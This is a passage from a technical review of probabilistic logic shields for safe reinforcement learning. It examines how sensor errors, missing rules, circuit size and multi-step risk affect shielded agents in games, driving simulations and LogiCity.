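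The harm is small and disappears once the reading rises to about 0.08. At a reading of 0.1, the shield raises true safety by about 0.003. The shield can therefore help even when its probabilities are inaccurate, as long as it ranks the actions roughly correctly. If the program multiplied every action's safety by the same factor, the factor would cancel out and the shielded policy would not change. Even with the mistaken rule probability of 0.3, the shield raises true safety from 0.592 to 0.624, although the correct rule would raise it to 0.763.

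Overestimating a danger can even make the car safer. A reading of 1 exaggerates the risk of accelerating, which is the most dangerous action anyway, and true safety rises to 0.850, but the car makes less progress when the road is clear. A false alarm about a safe action, however, makes the car less safe. Suppose the front sensor reads 0 and a rear sensor falsely detects a lorry close behind, so that a rule about rear-end collisions gives braking a safety of only 0.1. True safety then falls to 0.537.

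The covariance also depends on the base policy, so a shield with the same error can lower safety for one policy and raise it for another. If the base policy did nothing half the time and accelerated only a tenth of the time, a shield with a front reading of 0 would still raise true safety slightly, from 0.880 to 0.883. An error that does no harm early in training can therefore become harmful as the policy changes.

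The training method can also push the policy in the wrong direction. With the correct reading, the safety loss lowers the score of accelerating, with a gradient of −0.150. With a reading of 0, the gradient becomes +0.023, so the safety loss raises that score and trains the car to accelerate towards the obstacle. The reward can correct this only if it penalises crashes heavily enough.

### How noisy were the noisy sensors?

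Yang and colleagues tested their agents with noisy but very accurate sensors. For the grid games, they trained the sensor networks on random images, each with 30 fires and 30 stars, using enough training data to exceed 99% accuracy on 100 validation images. Even a perfect score on so few images would be compatible with a true error rate of about 3%. They don't report whether the probabilities were well calibrated. Networks this accurate often give readings close to 0 or 1. If these did too, the graded shield and the rounding shield would usually have treated actions almost identically.

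Sensor noise had no visible effect on PLPG's safety overall. Its average violation score was 0.34 with perfect sensors and 0.33 with noisy ones. Yang and colleagues selected α separately for each kind of sensor, which makes the comparison less exact. They used the same α for both only in Stars2, where PLPG had fewer violations with noisy sensors (0.35 compared with 0.42). Chance may explain this, or the uncertain readings may have helped by keeping the safety loss active.

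VSRL's results are more surprising, because Yang and colleagues say their experiments show that rounding the readings harms safety even when the sensors are this accurate. Perfect sensors need no rounding, so VSRL should have done better with them. But its average violation score was 0.58 with perfect sensors and 0.55 with noisy ones, and it had fewer violations with perfect sensors in only two of the six configurations. PLPG was safer than VSRL on average, but these results give little reason to think rounding was the cause.

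Stars1 comes closest to isolating the effect of sensor errors, because the fires stay in place and every move succeeds. Noise raised PLPG's violation score there only from 0.00 to 0.01, and the score for VSRL, which rounds its sensor readings, stayed at 0.00.

"Noise" is also a slightly misleading word for these errors. Yang and colleagues kept the sensor networks fixed while the agents trained, so the same image always produced the same reading, including any error. The policy network could still learn to avoid a fire that a sensor network missed, because it received the image too and a crash ended the chance to collect more stars.

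The missing rule for slipping in Stars2 seems to have caused far more violations than the sensor errors. With perfect sensors, PLPG's violation score was 0.00 in Stars1 and 0.42 in Stars2, or about 6,300 crashes. Even with a correct rule for slipping, reweighting alone might not have helped much, because a step past a fire would have had a safety of at least 0.9 and the shield would have lowered its probability only slightly. Most of the improvement would have had to come from the safety loss.

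Yang and colleagues never deliberately changed a rule to test the effect on the shield. No later study appears to have tested a probabilistic logic shield with gradually worse sensors, badly calibrated sensors or faulty rules. Chatterji and Acar came closest with their weak and strong shields, but these differ in how much they require of the agents, not in how well they describe the game.

### The car's inertia

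Yang and colleagues discuss a gap in the safety model for only one game, Car Racing. The sensors detect grass near the car but not the car's velocity. A fast car can slide onto the grass whatever it does next, so an action that satisfies the rules may still lead to a violation.

With perfect sensors, unshielded PPO had violation scores of 0.60 and 0.55 on the two tracks. VSRL did worse, with 0.84 and 0.67, which is 31% more violations on average. PLPG had 0.21 and 0.17. Since the sensors made no mistakes, these differences must come from the gap in the model and the way the agents trained.

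Yang and colleagues argue that when the sensors miss something important, an agent must be able to act slightly unsafely to learn. They say PPO, ε-VSRL and PLPG can do this, while VSRL relies on its sensors completely. The printed rules show how this could go wrong, because they forbid accelerating when there is grass on exactly one side. A car stopped at the edge of the track can then only brake, do nothing or turn its wheels, and none of these will get it moving again. If it is partly on the grass, a strict shield could keep it there.

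However, this argument doesn't explain why PLPG did so well with perfect sensors. Its shield then forbids the same actions as VSRL's, so PLPG can't act slightly unsafely either. Yet it scored almost the same as it did with noisy sensors, where its scores were 0.18 and 0.17.

PLPG's advantage must therefore come mostly from training. Across the two tracks, the average violation score with perfect sensors was 0.76 for VSRL, 0.45 for the agent with only the shielded policy gradient and 0.19 for full PLPG. If the software computed the safety loss from the base policy, contrary to the published formula, it would have taught the network not to propose accelerating near the grass. The network might then also have slowed the car a little earlier when it saw similar images, before the sensors detected any grass, which would partly make up for the missing velocity. This is only a guess, and the returns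 don't settle it. PLPG's return was lower than PPO's on the smoother track, as a slower car's would be, but higher on the curvier one.

Ascari and colleagues later created a similar gap in their simulated city. On one of their maps, the simulator repeats the agent's previous move with probability 0.3 instead of carrying out the new one. They say they assume the rules are correct, but the shield program for this map doesn't include this inertia. Suppose the agent is moving up and has a pedestrian in the next cell. The program assigns a safety of 0 to moving up and 1 to stopping, but stopping fails 30% of the time, so its true safety is 0.7. The shield still picks a better action than moving up, but it intervenes too late to make the agent safe.

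An agent with this one-step shield learned to reach its destination almost as efficiently as possible, but it had far more violations than agents whose shield learned from experience how likely a whole manoeuvre was to end safely. The learned shield reduced violations by 98% when Ascari and colleagues trained its safety estimates beforehand, and by 75% when it learned them along with the policy. Its estimates include the effect of inertia because they come from observed outcomes. However, the agents with the learned shield also chose whole manoeuvres instead of single moves, which may explain some of the difference.

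### Learning to read images from rule violations

Yang and colleagues needed labelled images to train their sensors. Han and colleagues' neuro-symbolic action masking (NSAM) replaces these labels with much simpler feedback about whether a move led to a violation.

One test game is Visual Sudoku, in which the agent sees a picture of a small board with handwritten digits and fills in one cell at a time. The designer supplies a list of possible facts, such as "the top left cell contains a 1", and constraints on them, such as that a cell can't contain two numbers. Each action also has a precondition. For example, the agent may write a 1 in a cell only if there is no 1 in the same row or column.

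Han and colleagues first compile the constraints into a probabilistic sentential decision diagram (PSDD), a circuit that assigns probabilities to complete descriptions of the board. Any description that violates the constraints gets a probability of zero. A neural network sets the circuit's remaining parameters from the image. Summing the probabilities of all descriptions that satisfy an action's precondition gives P̂(a|s), the estimated chance that the action is allowed.

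The agent then makes a move and receives a label y, which is 1 if neither the old nor the new state violates the constraints and 0 otherwise. The recognition network learns by reducing the loss

−[ y · log P̂(a|s) + (1 − y) · log(1 − P̂(a|s)) ]

Suppose the network estimates a 0.7 probability that writing a 1 in some cell is allowed, but the move breaks the rules. The loss is −log 0.3 = 1.20, and reducing it makes the network more likely to recognise a 1 in that row or column next time, without needing a label for the digit it misread. Before each move, the agent masks every action whose precondition fails in the most likely description of the board.

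Han and colleagues compared NSAM with PLPG and five other methods on 16 puzzle tasks, with five runs per task. They measured the share of episodes with at least one violation. For each type of puzzle, this table shows the task in which PLPG had the highest violation rate:

| Task | PPO | PLPG | NSAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, 5 × 5 | 100% | 18.3% | 4.3% |
| Ten queens on a chessboard | 100% | 98.2% | 1.5% |
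| Graph colouring, second graph | 100% | 18.7% | 0.7% |
| Visual Sudoku, 5 × 5 | 100% | 53.7% | 2.5% |

NSAM had fewer violations than PLPG in all 16 tasks, with an average rate of 1.5% compared with 24.8%. Its final reward was at least as high in every task.

This comparison shows that NSAM can learn to recognise the relevant facts, but it doesn't show that masking is better than graded shielding. Han and colleagues don't state what sensors they gave PLPG. With exact facts and the same preconditions, PLPG's shield would give every forbidden move a probability of zero, so its violations must have come from faulty sensor readings, different rules or positions with no permitted move left. A fairer test would give both methods the same recognition network.

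The constraints help NSAM learn. When Han and colleagues replaced the PSDD with an ordinary neural network, performance became highly unstable. In another experiment, they trained agents on a single rule-breaking move. PPO-Lagrangian learned to avoid only that move, while NSAM lowered the probability of four related moves because its preconditions ruled them all out for the same reason.

NSAM still needs the designer to supply the list of facts, the constraints, the preconditions and a reliable way to detect violations. Han and colleagues leave unknown or incorrect constraints to future work. The agent also has to break rules to learn, and NSAM's violation rate was highest early in training, before the recognition network had improved. This is harmless in Sudoku, but a car would have to do this part of its learning in a simulator or from recorded accidents. Because the agent acts on the single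 most likely description, it ignores a 40% chance of an obstacle, just as a rounding shield does.

### Allowing for misread states

Other researchers make the shield more cautious to allow for perception errors. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a network's single answer into a set of plausible answers. In its standard form, the designer runs the network on images it wasn't trained on and records how much probability it gives to the correct answer. If that probability is at least, say, 0.08 for 95% of the images, the set for a new image contains every answer with a probability of at least 0.08. The correct answer will then be in the set about 95% of the time, provided the new images resemble the ones used to set the threshold. The threshold comes from the network's measured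 errors, so the method works even if the network is overconfident.

The shield permits an action only if it is safe for every state in the set. Scarbro and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot that stands in for an aircraft following the centre line of a taxiway. A network uses a camera image to estimate which of five positions and which of three headings the robot is in. The unmodified shield treats the network's best guess as correct.

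Scarbro and colleagues analysed a probabilistic model of the robot and its perception errors, without driving the robot itself. In this analysis, the cautious shield generally lowered the probability of leaving the taxiway or turning too far. But higher guarantees require larger sets of possible states, which make it more likely that no action is safe for every state in the set and the robot gets stuck. With a 95% guarantee, the robot rarely got stuck and completed its task more often than with the unmodified shield. At 99% and 99.5%, it got stuck so often that it completed the task less often.

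The method requires a known model of the robot's movements and labelled images that represent what the robot will see. Such images are difficult to collect because the shield changes where the robot goes and therefore what it sees. Scarbro and colleagues suggest collecting new images with the shielded robot and repeating the procedure, but they haven't yet shown that this would provide the safety guarantee they want.

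*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) uses the agent's whole history of observations instead of a single image. It computes a range of probabilities for where the agent might be and permits an action only if its chance of being safe stays above a threshold throughout that range. Like a probabilistic logic shield, this method represents uncertainty with probabilities, but it then either allows or blocks each action. It assumes that the designer knows how actions change the state.

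### Correcting the rules

If a rule is right but its probability is wrong, data can help correct the probability. Fierens and colleagues' work on ProbLog includes a method for estimating probabilities from examples, even if each example records only some of the facts. A designer could use it to replace a guessed crash probability with one that fits driving records. The records would have to contain enough crashes, and the method would not add a missing rule.

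Changing the rules themselves is harder. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) does this for a shield that allows or blocks actions. The shield's specification separates assumptions about the environment from guarantees about the agent's behaviour. In one example, an agent controls a pump in a mine. The pump must run when the water is high, to prevent flooding, and stay off when there is methane, to prevent an explosion. The designer assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, no setting of the pump satisfies both guarantees, and the original specification doesn't determine what the shield should do.

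When a monitor detects an event that contradicts the assumptions, the system pauses the agent. A program that learns logical rules from examples then weakens the assumptions until they fit what happened. Another program checks whether a controller could still meet all the guarantees. If none could, it produces a strategy the environment could use to stop any controller from meeting them all, and the learning program uses this strategy to weaken the guarantees too. Finally, the system builds a new shield from the repaired specification.

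Georgescu and colleagues report that agents with this shield complied fully with the logical rules and earned close to the highest possible reward, in the mine and in the Atari game Seaquest. But full compliance means less if the repair has removed a safety requirement. In the mine, for example, the system could restore consistency by no longer requiring the pump to run when there is methane, which would allow the mine to flood. The changes are readable, so an engineer can see which requirement the system has weakened.

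The method needs an expert to write the initial specification and a function that correctly translates each state into the specification's facts. It also detects a false assumption only after something contradicts it, which may be too late to prevent an accident. No one appears to have adapted it to probabilistic logic shields, and it would solve only part of the inertia problem. A monitor could detect that a car sometimes keeps moving after it brakes, and the system could then drop the assumption that braking always works. But if speed isn't among the facts, no repaired rule can distinguish a slow car that will stop in time from a fast one that won't.

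## How fast does the computing cost grow?

A designer can close some gaps in a safety model by adding facts and rules, for example about a car's speed or what may happen two steps from now, but the shield then takes longer to compute. A program with n yes-or-no facts has 2ⁿ possible combinations. The four sensors of a one-step Pacman shield have 16 combinations, while the 40 sensors of a four-step shield have about 1.1 trillion.

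Computing an exact probability from such a program is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. Every known algorithm for that takes exponential time in the worst case.

### Compiling a program into a circuit

ProbLog does the hardest part of the computation once, before training, by turning the program into a circuit of additions and multiplications, a technique called knowledge compilation. Yang and colleagues illustrate it with a small program for an agent that may have a ghost on either side. The agent goes left with probability 0.6, goes right with probability 0.2 and otherwise does nothing. According to the sensors, the probability of a ghost is 0.8 on the left and 0.1 on the right. The agent crashes if it moves towards a ghost.

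This program has 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible worlds, and the agent crashes in four of them. A circuit can compute the probability of a crash without listing the worlds. One node multiplies the probability of going left by the probability of a ghost there, which gives 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. A second node does the same for the right, which gives 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. A third adds the two results to get 0.50. The circuit has seven nodes, including its four inputs.

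A similar circuit computes the probability of safety as 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.50. The middle term, 0.12, is the probability of going left and staying safe, so the shielded policy goes left with probability 0.12 / 0.50 = 0.24 instead of 0.6.

Adding the two crash probabilities is correct only because the agent can't go left and right at once. Suppose two ghosts could each independently reach the agent with probability 0.5. Adding would give 1, but the correct probability that at least one arrives is 0.75. The compiler therefore splits the event into two cases that can't overlap. Either the first ghost arrives, or it doesn't and the second does. This gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. *KLay* (Maene, Derkinderen and Zuidberg Dos Martires, 2024) calls this lack of overlap determinism. Multiplication needs a second property, decomposability, which means that the factors share no variables.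 A large program may need many such splits, which can make the circuit exponentially larger than the program.

Once the circuit exists, each query takes time proportional to the number of nodes in the circuit. If the reading for the left-hand ghost drops to 0.3, the same three operations give a crash probability of 0.20. Compilation remains #P-hard, but the designer does it only once.

### Looking further ahead in Pacman

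Yang and colleagues measured the cost of looking up to four steps ahead in Pacman. They ran their experiments on Intel Xeon E3-1225 processors, without graphics cards. The column for 600,000 evaluations multiplies their evaluation time by the number of training steps:

| Steps ahead | Sensors | Circuit size | One evaluation | 600,000 evaluations | Return | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
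| 1 | 4 | 116 | 0.01 s | 1.7 hours | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 12 | 1,073 | 0.08 s | 13 hours | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 24 | 8,246 | 0.66 s | 4.6 days | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 40 | 373,676 | 27.39 s | 190 days | – | – |

Evaluation time is proportional to the circuit's size, as expected from the theory, at roughly 80 microseconds per node. The problem is the size, which grows about ninefold with the second step, eightfold with the third and 45-fold with the fourth. Compilation took less than two seconds for the first three circuits and 16 seconds for the largest, so it was not the bottleneck.

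The two-step scores match the scores for PLPG with perfect sensors in Pacman1, where a violation score of 1 represents 7,000 crashes. If the whole table uses that configuration, adding the second step prevented about 1,200 crashes and adding the third prevented about 560 more, while each added step made an evaluation about eight times slower. Yang and colleagues don't report a trained agent for four steps.

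The training times in the table assume that one evaluation covers one decision, which Yang and colleagues don't specify. An evaluation might instead cover a batch of 512 recorded states, the batch size used in training. PPO collected 2,048 steps at a time and went through them 15 times, so a full run needed about 17,600 batches. With the four-step shield, these would take 5.6 days at 27.39 seconds per batch, plus the time to compute the agent's decisions while it acts. If the software evaluated every recorded state separately in each of the 15 passes, the total would be far more than 190 days.

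The agent could avoid those repeated evaluations by storing the five action safeties for each state when it acts and reusing them in every later pass. The safeties for a recorded state stay the same because the sensor networks don't change during training, and the training formulas use nothing else from the circuit.

For a vehicle, the delay before each decision would matter more than the training time. If the table does give the time per decision, a car at 50 km/h would travel 9 metres while a three-step shield computed its answer and 380 metres while a four-step shield did.

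### The assumptions in the two-step program

Yang and colleagues print the two-step Pacman program. To simplify, it assumes that the agent makes one move and then stands still, and that each ghost may stay where it is or enter any neighbouring cell at each step. The program gives the ghosts' moves no probabilities and treats every cell a ghost could reach as dangerous.

An action is therefore safe only if no ghost is within two moves of the cell where the agent ends up. If there is a ghost two cells to the left, the program sensibly rules out staying and moving left, and allows the other three moves. The program fails when the ghost is closer. A ghost in the next cell on the left is within two moves of every cell the agent might move to, so all five actions have a safety of zero and the reweighting formula divides by zero. If the sensor gives that ghost a probability of 0.99 and the others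 read zero, all five actions have a safety of 0.01 and the shield leaves the policy unchanged, even though moving away is better than moving into the ghost.

The sensors also don't reach far enough, covering only the 12 cells within two moves of the agent. The program has no fact for a ghost three cells to the right, so it counts a move right as safe even though the ghost can reach the agent at the second step. After each takes one step, they may be in neighbouring cells, where the shield gives no guidance. This may help explain why the agent still crashed so often with perfect sensors.

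These assumptions should also have made the shield require much less computation than the table shows. For a fixed action, safety is the product of (1 − reading) over the sensors from which a ghost could reach the agent's new cell. For two steps, computing this for all five actions takes about 40 multiplications, while the compiled circuit has 1,073 nodes. Under the same assumptions, four steps would take fewer than 200 multiplications, compared with 373,676 nodes in the circuit.

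Yang and colleagues don't print the longer programs. Either those programs used less restrictive assumptions, or the compiler produced circuits far larger than necessary. The table therefore shows how much computation these particular programs needed when compiled in one way, and a designer might be able to look four steps ahead with much less computation by rewriting the rules.

### What makes a shield expensive

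Sensors do not always account for most of the computation. Covering every cell within N moves takes 2N(N+1) sensors, so their number grows only with the square of the horizon. If each rule depends on a single sensor, as in the driving example, each extra sensor adds only a few nodes to the circuit.

Ascari and colleagues report training times for one-step shields on a laptop. On the map with four sensors, 100,000 steps took 106 seconds without a shield and 126 seconds with one. On the map with eight sensors, the shield raised the time from 100 to 182 seconds. The shield thus added 0.2 milliseconds per step on the first map and 0.8 on the second, far less than the 10 milliseconds in Yang and colleagues' table, although the hardware and software were different. A one-step shield of this size is therefore fast enough for most simulations.

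A longer horizon requires much more computation when the program has to track different sequences of events. An agent with five actions has 25 possible plans for two steps and 625 for four. Yang and colleagues avoid this growth by assuming that the agent stands still. Assigning probabilities to the ghosts' moves would add a random choice for each ghost at each step. Ascari and colleagues cite the sharp rise in computation and the need to know how the environment behaves as reasons to learn long-term safety from experience instead.

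Adding actions to a one-step shield takes much less computation, because each new action adds one branch to the circuit. Adding agents also takes little computation if each has its own shield, as in Chatterji and Acar's experiments. A single shield for the joint moves of five agents, with five actions each, would have to evaluate 3,125 combinations.

Continuous actions are a different kind of problem. The shield program has to list every action, and a steering angle can take infinitely many values. The five fixed actions in Car Racing avoid the problem, but dividing steering, throttle and brake into ten levels each would give 1,000 combinations and still make the steering coarse. With truly continuous actions, the sum in the formula for policy safety becomes an integral:

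P_π(safe|s) = ∫ π(a|s) · P(safe|s,a) da

The shield would have to compute or approximate this integral and then draw an action from the reweighted distribution. Yang and colleagues suggest that extensions of probabilistic logic programming could handle it. One such extension, DeepSeaProbLog from KU Leuven, allows a fact such as a monster's position to follow a normal distribution. No published study appears to have used such an extension for a shield with continuous actions.

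### Faster circuits

Graphics processors (GPUs) do many identical operations at once, which suits neural networks but not ordinary logic circuits, whose connections are sparse and irregular. Software that combines neural networks with logic circuits has usually evaluated the circuits one node at a time, often on the main processor.

KLay, which Maene and colleagues developed at KU Leuven and Örebro University, reorganises a circuit into layers. The nodes in each layer either all add or all multiply, and they take inputs only from the layer below. Where a connection would skip a layer, KLay inserts a node that passes the value on unchanged. It also merges duplicate parts of the circuit. The computer can then process a whole layer at once by collecting the input values and combining them in groups, two operations that standard machine learning libraries do quickly.

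Maene and colleagues tested KLay on four tasks that combine neural networks with logical constraints, such as finding a cheap path across a map from the game Warcraft. These are the times for one forward and backward pass through the circuit with a batch of 128 examples:

| Task | Circuit nodes | Node by node, main processor | KLay, main processor | KLay, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, 4 × 4 | 2,408 | 17 ms | 0.45 ms | 0.46 ms |
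| Path on a grid, 4 × 4 | 6,610 | 46 ms | 0.53 ms | 0.49 ms |
| Hierarchical labels | 9,730 | 127 ms | 1.41 ms | 1.03 ms |
| Warcraft path, 12 × 12 | 1,110,234 | 11,485 ms | 18.55 ms | 1.59 ms |

On the Warcraft task, KLay on the GPU was about 7,200 times as fast as the node-by-node method on the CPU. Moving the node-by-node method to the GPU made it slower, at 18.9 seconds. KLay's pass through the circuit took less time than the pass through the task's neural network, which took 2.8 milliseconds on the GPU.

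The Warcraft circuit is three times as large as the four-step Pacman circuit. If the Pacman circuit ran as fast as the Warcraft one, 600,000 evaluations would take about 16 minutes instead of 190 days. But KLay doesn't make compilation easier or stop circuits from growing. If each extra step kept multiplying the evaluation time by about 40, little more than two extra steps would cancel out a 7,200-fold speed-up.

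Maene and colleagues mention Yang and colleagues' work as an example of logic making neural systems safer, but none of their tests involves a shield. Ascari and colleagues, who trained shielded agents two years later, don't cite KLay. There appears to be no published test of KLay with a shield.

### Approximate answers

A shield could also use an approximate probability. Scallop, another system that combines neural networks with logic, considers only the k most likely explanations of a result. A shield that did the same could greatly underestimate danger. Suppose ten sensors each report a ghost with probability 0.1, and any one ghost would cause a crash. The exact crash probability is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65, but with k = 3 the estimate is only 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27.

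The approximation isn't always faster either. Maene and colleagues compared Scallop, using three explanations, with exact methods on a standard task where a network learns to add numbers from images of handwritten digits. For two-digit numbers, one pass through the training data took 601 seconds with Scallop and 323 seconds with DeepProbLog, an exact system based on ProbLog. KLay, also exact, took 1.25 seconds on a GPU, partly because it can process examples in batches, which the other two can't.

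The shield could also estimate safety by random sampling, simulating each action many times and counting how often the outcome is safe. With 1,000 simulations, the estimate for an action with a safety of 0.28 would typically be off by about 0.014, however many sensors the program had. Rare dangers are harder to estimate. If an action leads to a crash once in a thousand times, 1,000 simulations would contain no crash 37% of the time.

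De Smet, Venturato and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Neurosymbolic Markov Models*, combine sampling with exact inference for problems that unfold over time. An ordinary logic program treats a whole sequence as one large problem. Their method works one step at a time, since the next state depends only on the current one, and so doesn't have to consider every possible sequence. It keeps a collection of sampled states, called particles, computes the probabilities of the next step exactly for each particle, then draws new samples and repeats. A neural network can predict what happens next where the rules don't determine it.

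In one experiment, De Smet and colleagues tested a model on a prediction close to the one a look-ahead shield needs. In a grid world based on NetHack, the model receives the agent's starting position and a list of its actions, and predicts whether enemies will kill the agent along the way. The model is given the rules of movement and damage but has to learn how the enemies behave. The researchers trained it on 10-step sequences with one enemy, then tested it on sequences of up to 20 steps, with up to two enemies and a larger grid.

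The new method scored between 57% and 78% in balanced accuracy across the eight settings. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates for fatal and non-fatal sequences, and guessing gives 50%. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, did better under the training conditions, at 76% compared with 64%, but fell to 50% or less on every 20-step test. In a separate experiment that generated images of 10-step sequences, the new method processed a batch in about a quarter of a second. An earlier system that combined neural networks with logic did not finish one sequence in six hours, even on a 3 × 3 grid.

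The method can thus handle horizons that were too long for the four-step Pacman shield, but these predictions would be too unreliable to protect an agent by themselves. De Smet and colleagues leave reinforcement learning to future work, so they haven't tested the method in a shield.

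## Can the shield foresee danger several steps away?

An action can be safe now and still leave the agent with no safe action at the next step. *Safe Exploration for Identifying Linear Systems via Robust Optimization* (Lu, Zinkevich and colleagues, 2017) gives a small numerical example. A system has two variables, x and y, and x must not exceed 1. At every step, the new x equals half the old x plus the old y, and the controller chooses the new y. Suppose x is 0.5 and y is 0, and the controller sets y to 1. The next x is 0.25, so this action passes a one-step check. But the x after that is 0.125 + 1 = 1.125, and the controller's next action can't change it.

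Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, call a state irrecoverable if it is not itself a violation but every sequence of actions leads to one. Their example is a car too close to a pedestrian to stop in time. Suppose a car is moving 4 cells per step and braking reduces its speed by 1 each step. Even if it brakes at once, it travels another 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 cells. If a pedestrian is standing 5 cells ahead, the braking car moves 3 cells safely in the first step but hits the pedestrian in the second.

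Thomas and colleagues point out that in this situation the agent never has to look further ahead than the time it takes to stop. *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) gives the example of a fast car on a slippery road, which needs longer to stop. Thomas and colleagues' method learns a model of the environment and trains the agent on imagined runs of ten steps, with a penalty for violations. Longer runs would reveal dangers that take longer to develop, but the model's errors build up with each predicted step.

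### Small risks over many steps

A one-step shield also does little about small risks that add up. If every action has a safety of 0.99 and the risks are independent, the chance of completing 200 steps without a violation is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Raising that chance to 90% would require a safety of about 0.9995 per action.

Suppose an agent at a junction is equally likely to take either of two streets. One is perfectly safe. In the other, every action has a safety of 0.99 for 20 steps, which gives an 18% chance of a violation overall. The one-step shield compares only 0.99 with 1, so it lowers the probability of taking the risky street from 50% to 49.7%. Once the agent is in that street, all its actions are equally risky, so the shield doesn't change their probabilities.

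Writing later steps into the ProbLog program, as Yang and colleagues did for Pacman, soon requires too much computation. Ascari and colleagues, who include De Raedt and Marra from the original team, instead developed probabilistic option shielding (POS), in which the agent learns from experience how safe a longer behaviour is.

### The safety of an option

An option is a behaviour that lasts several steps, such as driving to the next junction. Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced the idea in 1999. An option o has three parts: the states in which the agent may start it, a policy that chooses individual actions while it runs, and a probability β(s) that it ends on reaching state s. The agent's main policy, Π, chooses only among options, and does so again each time an option ends.

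Ascari and colleagues define the safety of an option as

P(safe|s,o) = E [ P(safe|s₀,a₀) · P(safe|s₁,a₁) · … · P(safe|s_T₋₁,a_T₋₁) ]

The option starts in state s₀ = s and lasts T steps. The factors are the one-step action safeties from the ProbLog program, and E is an average over the ways the option might unfold. The shield then reweights options as it previously reweighted actions:

Π⁺(o|s) = Π(o|s) · P(safe|s,o) / P_Π(safe|s)

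An option that lasts one step and takes one fixed action has the same safety as that action, so the original shield is a special case.

Suppose an agent must choose between two streets, each treated as an option. The first always takes three steps, with action safeties of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8, so its safety is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.684. The second has a safety of 0.93 on its first step and is perfectly safe after that, so its safety is 0.93. If the base policy gives both streets equal probability, a one-step shield slightly favours the first, because 0.95 is more than 0.93. An option shield compares 0.684 with 0.93 and takes the first street only 42% of the time.

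Multiplying the safeties assumes that, given the path, the risks at different steps are independent. This can exaggerate the danger of long options. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a whole road is icy and a 90% chance that none of it is, and ice would certainly make the car crash. A five-step option on this road has a safety of 0.9, but the program gives each step a safety of 0.9 and multiplies them to get 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59.

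### A recursive form and its fixed point

The product can also be computed one step at a time:

P(safe|s,o) = E [ P(safe|s,a) · ( β(s′) + (1 − β(s′)) · P(safe|s′,o) ) ]

The first factor is the safety of the current action. If the option ends in the next state, s′, there is no other factor. If it continues, the first factor is multiplied by the safety of the remaining steps. In the three-step example, the last step has a safety of 0.8, the last two steps have 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and all three have 0.95 × 0.72 = 0.684.

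Averaging over next states accounts for the environment's randomness. Suppose after the first step the car has a 30% chance of sliding into a side street, where the rest of the option has a safety of only 0.4. The option's safety is then 0.95 × (0.7 × 0.72 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 0.593, and the ProbLog program needs no rule about sliding.

Ascari and colleagues prove that the recursive equation has exactly one solution if the option always ends within some fixed number of steps, N. Starting from any guesses between 0 and 1, N rounds of applying the equation to every state give that solution exactly. The initial guesses affect the result only through runs in which the option has not yet ended, so after k rounds their influence is at most the probability that the option lasts more than k steps. That probability is zero once k reaches N.

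Some condition of this kind is necessary. For an option that stands still forever in perfect safety, the equation only sets the value equal to itself, so every number from 0 to 1 is a solution. But the same argument works under the weaker condition that there are finitely many states and the option is certain to end eventually. The influence of the guesses then still approaches zero, though it may never reach it.

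This matters for one of the test maps, where random moves can keep pushing the agent off course and the option itself has no fixed limit. Ascari and colleagues note that limiting the episode's length would provide one. Strictly, the state would then have to include the time remaining, which their agent does not observe. The weaker condition avoids this problem.

### Learning the estimate from experience

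The theorem describes an exact calculation, which requires the probability of each next state. Without those probabilities, the agent keeps an estimate P̂(safe|s,o), called the safety critic, and adjusts it after every step of an option. It first computes a target from what actually happened:

y = P(safe|s,a) · ( β(s′) + (1 − β(s′)) · P̂(safe|s′,o) )

Then it moves the old estimate towards the target, with a step size η between 0 and 1:

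P̂(safe|s,o) ← P̂(safe|s,o) + η · (y − P̂(safe|s,o))

This is temporal-difference learning, the same technique that Q-learning uses for rewards. With η = 1, each target simply replaces the old estimate. If all three estimates in the example start at 0.5, they change as follows each time the agent completes the option:

| Completed runs | Estimate at the start | Estimate after one step | Estimate after two steps |
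|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.475 | 0.45 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.428 | 0.72 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.684 | 0.72 | 0.8 |

Information about danger moves back one step per run. If a pedestrian stood at the far end of a 12-cell street, an agent that learned only this way might hit them a dozen times before the estimate at the junction changed. The neural critic in Ascari and colleagues' main experiments reduces this problem by storing up to 500,000 past transitions and learning from them repeatedly. They also tested a critic that stores its estimates in a table. For training on the map with random moves, where this critic learned alongside the agent, they set η to 1, so one lucky run could erase what the agent had learned from a crash.

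Earlier safety critics rated single actions. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) trained one to estimate the chance that an agent would eventually fail after a given action, and blocked actions above a risk threshold. *Recovery RL* (2020) first trained a similar critic on previously recorded data. The chance of eventual failure depends on how the agent behaves afterwards. As Srinivasan and colleagues explain, if the data include reckless behaviour from early in training, even a cautious action can get a poor rating because of what the agent did next.

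Options avoid this problem because their internal policies are fixed. The safety of driving to the next junction doesn't depend on how often the agent chooses to go there, so Ascari and colleagues can train the critic on data from any policy over options. However, the estimate doesn't cover what happens after the option ends.

### Two maps in LogiCity

*LogiCity* (2024) introduced the simulator that Ascari and colleagues use. Its cars and pedestrians move through a grid city under logical rules, such as stopping when an ambulance is close. In the original driving task, the agent doesn't receive the rules and is tested on combinations of road users that it didn't meet in training. PPO completed 33% of trips in the easiest mode and 12% in the hardest mode in time and without breaking a rule.

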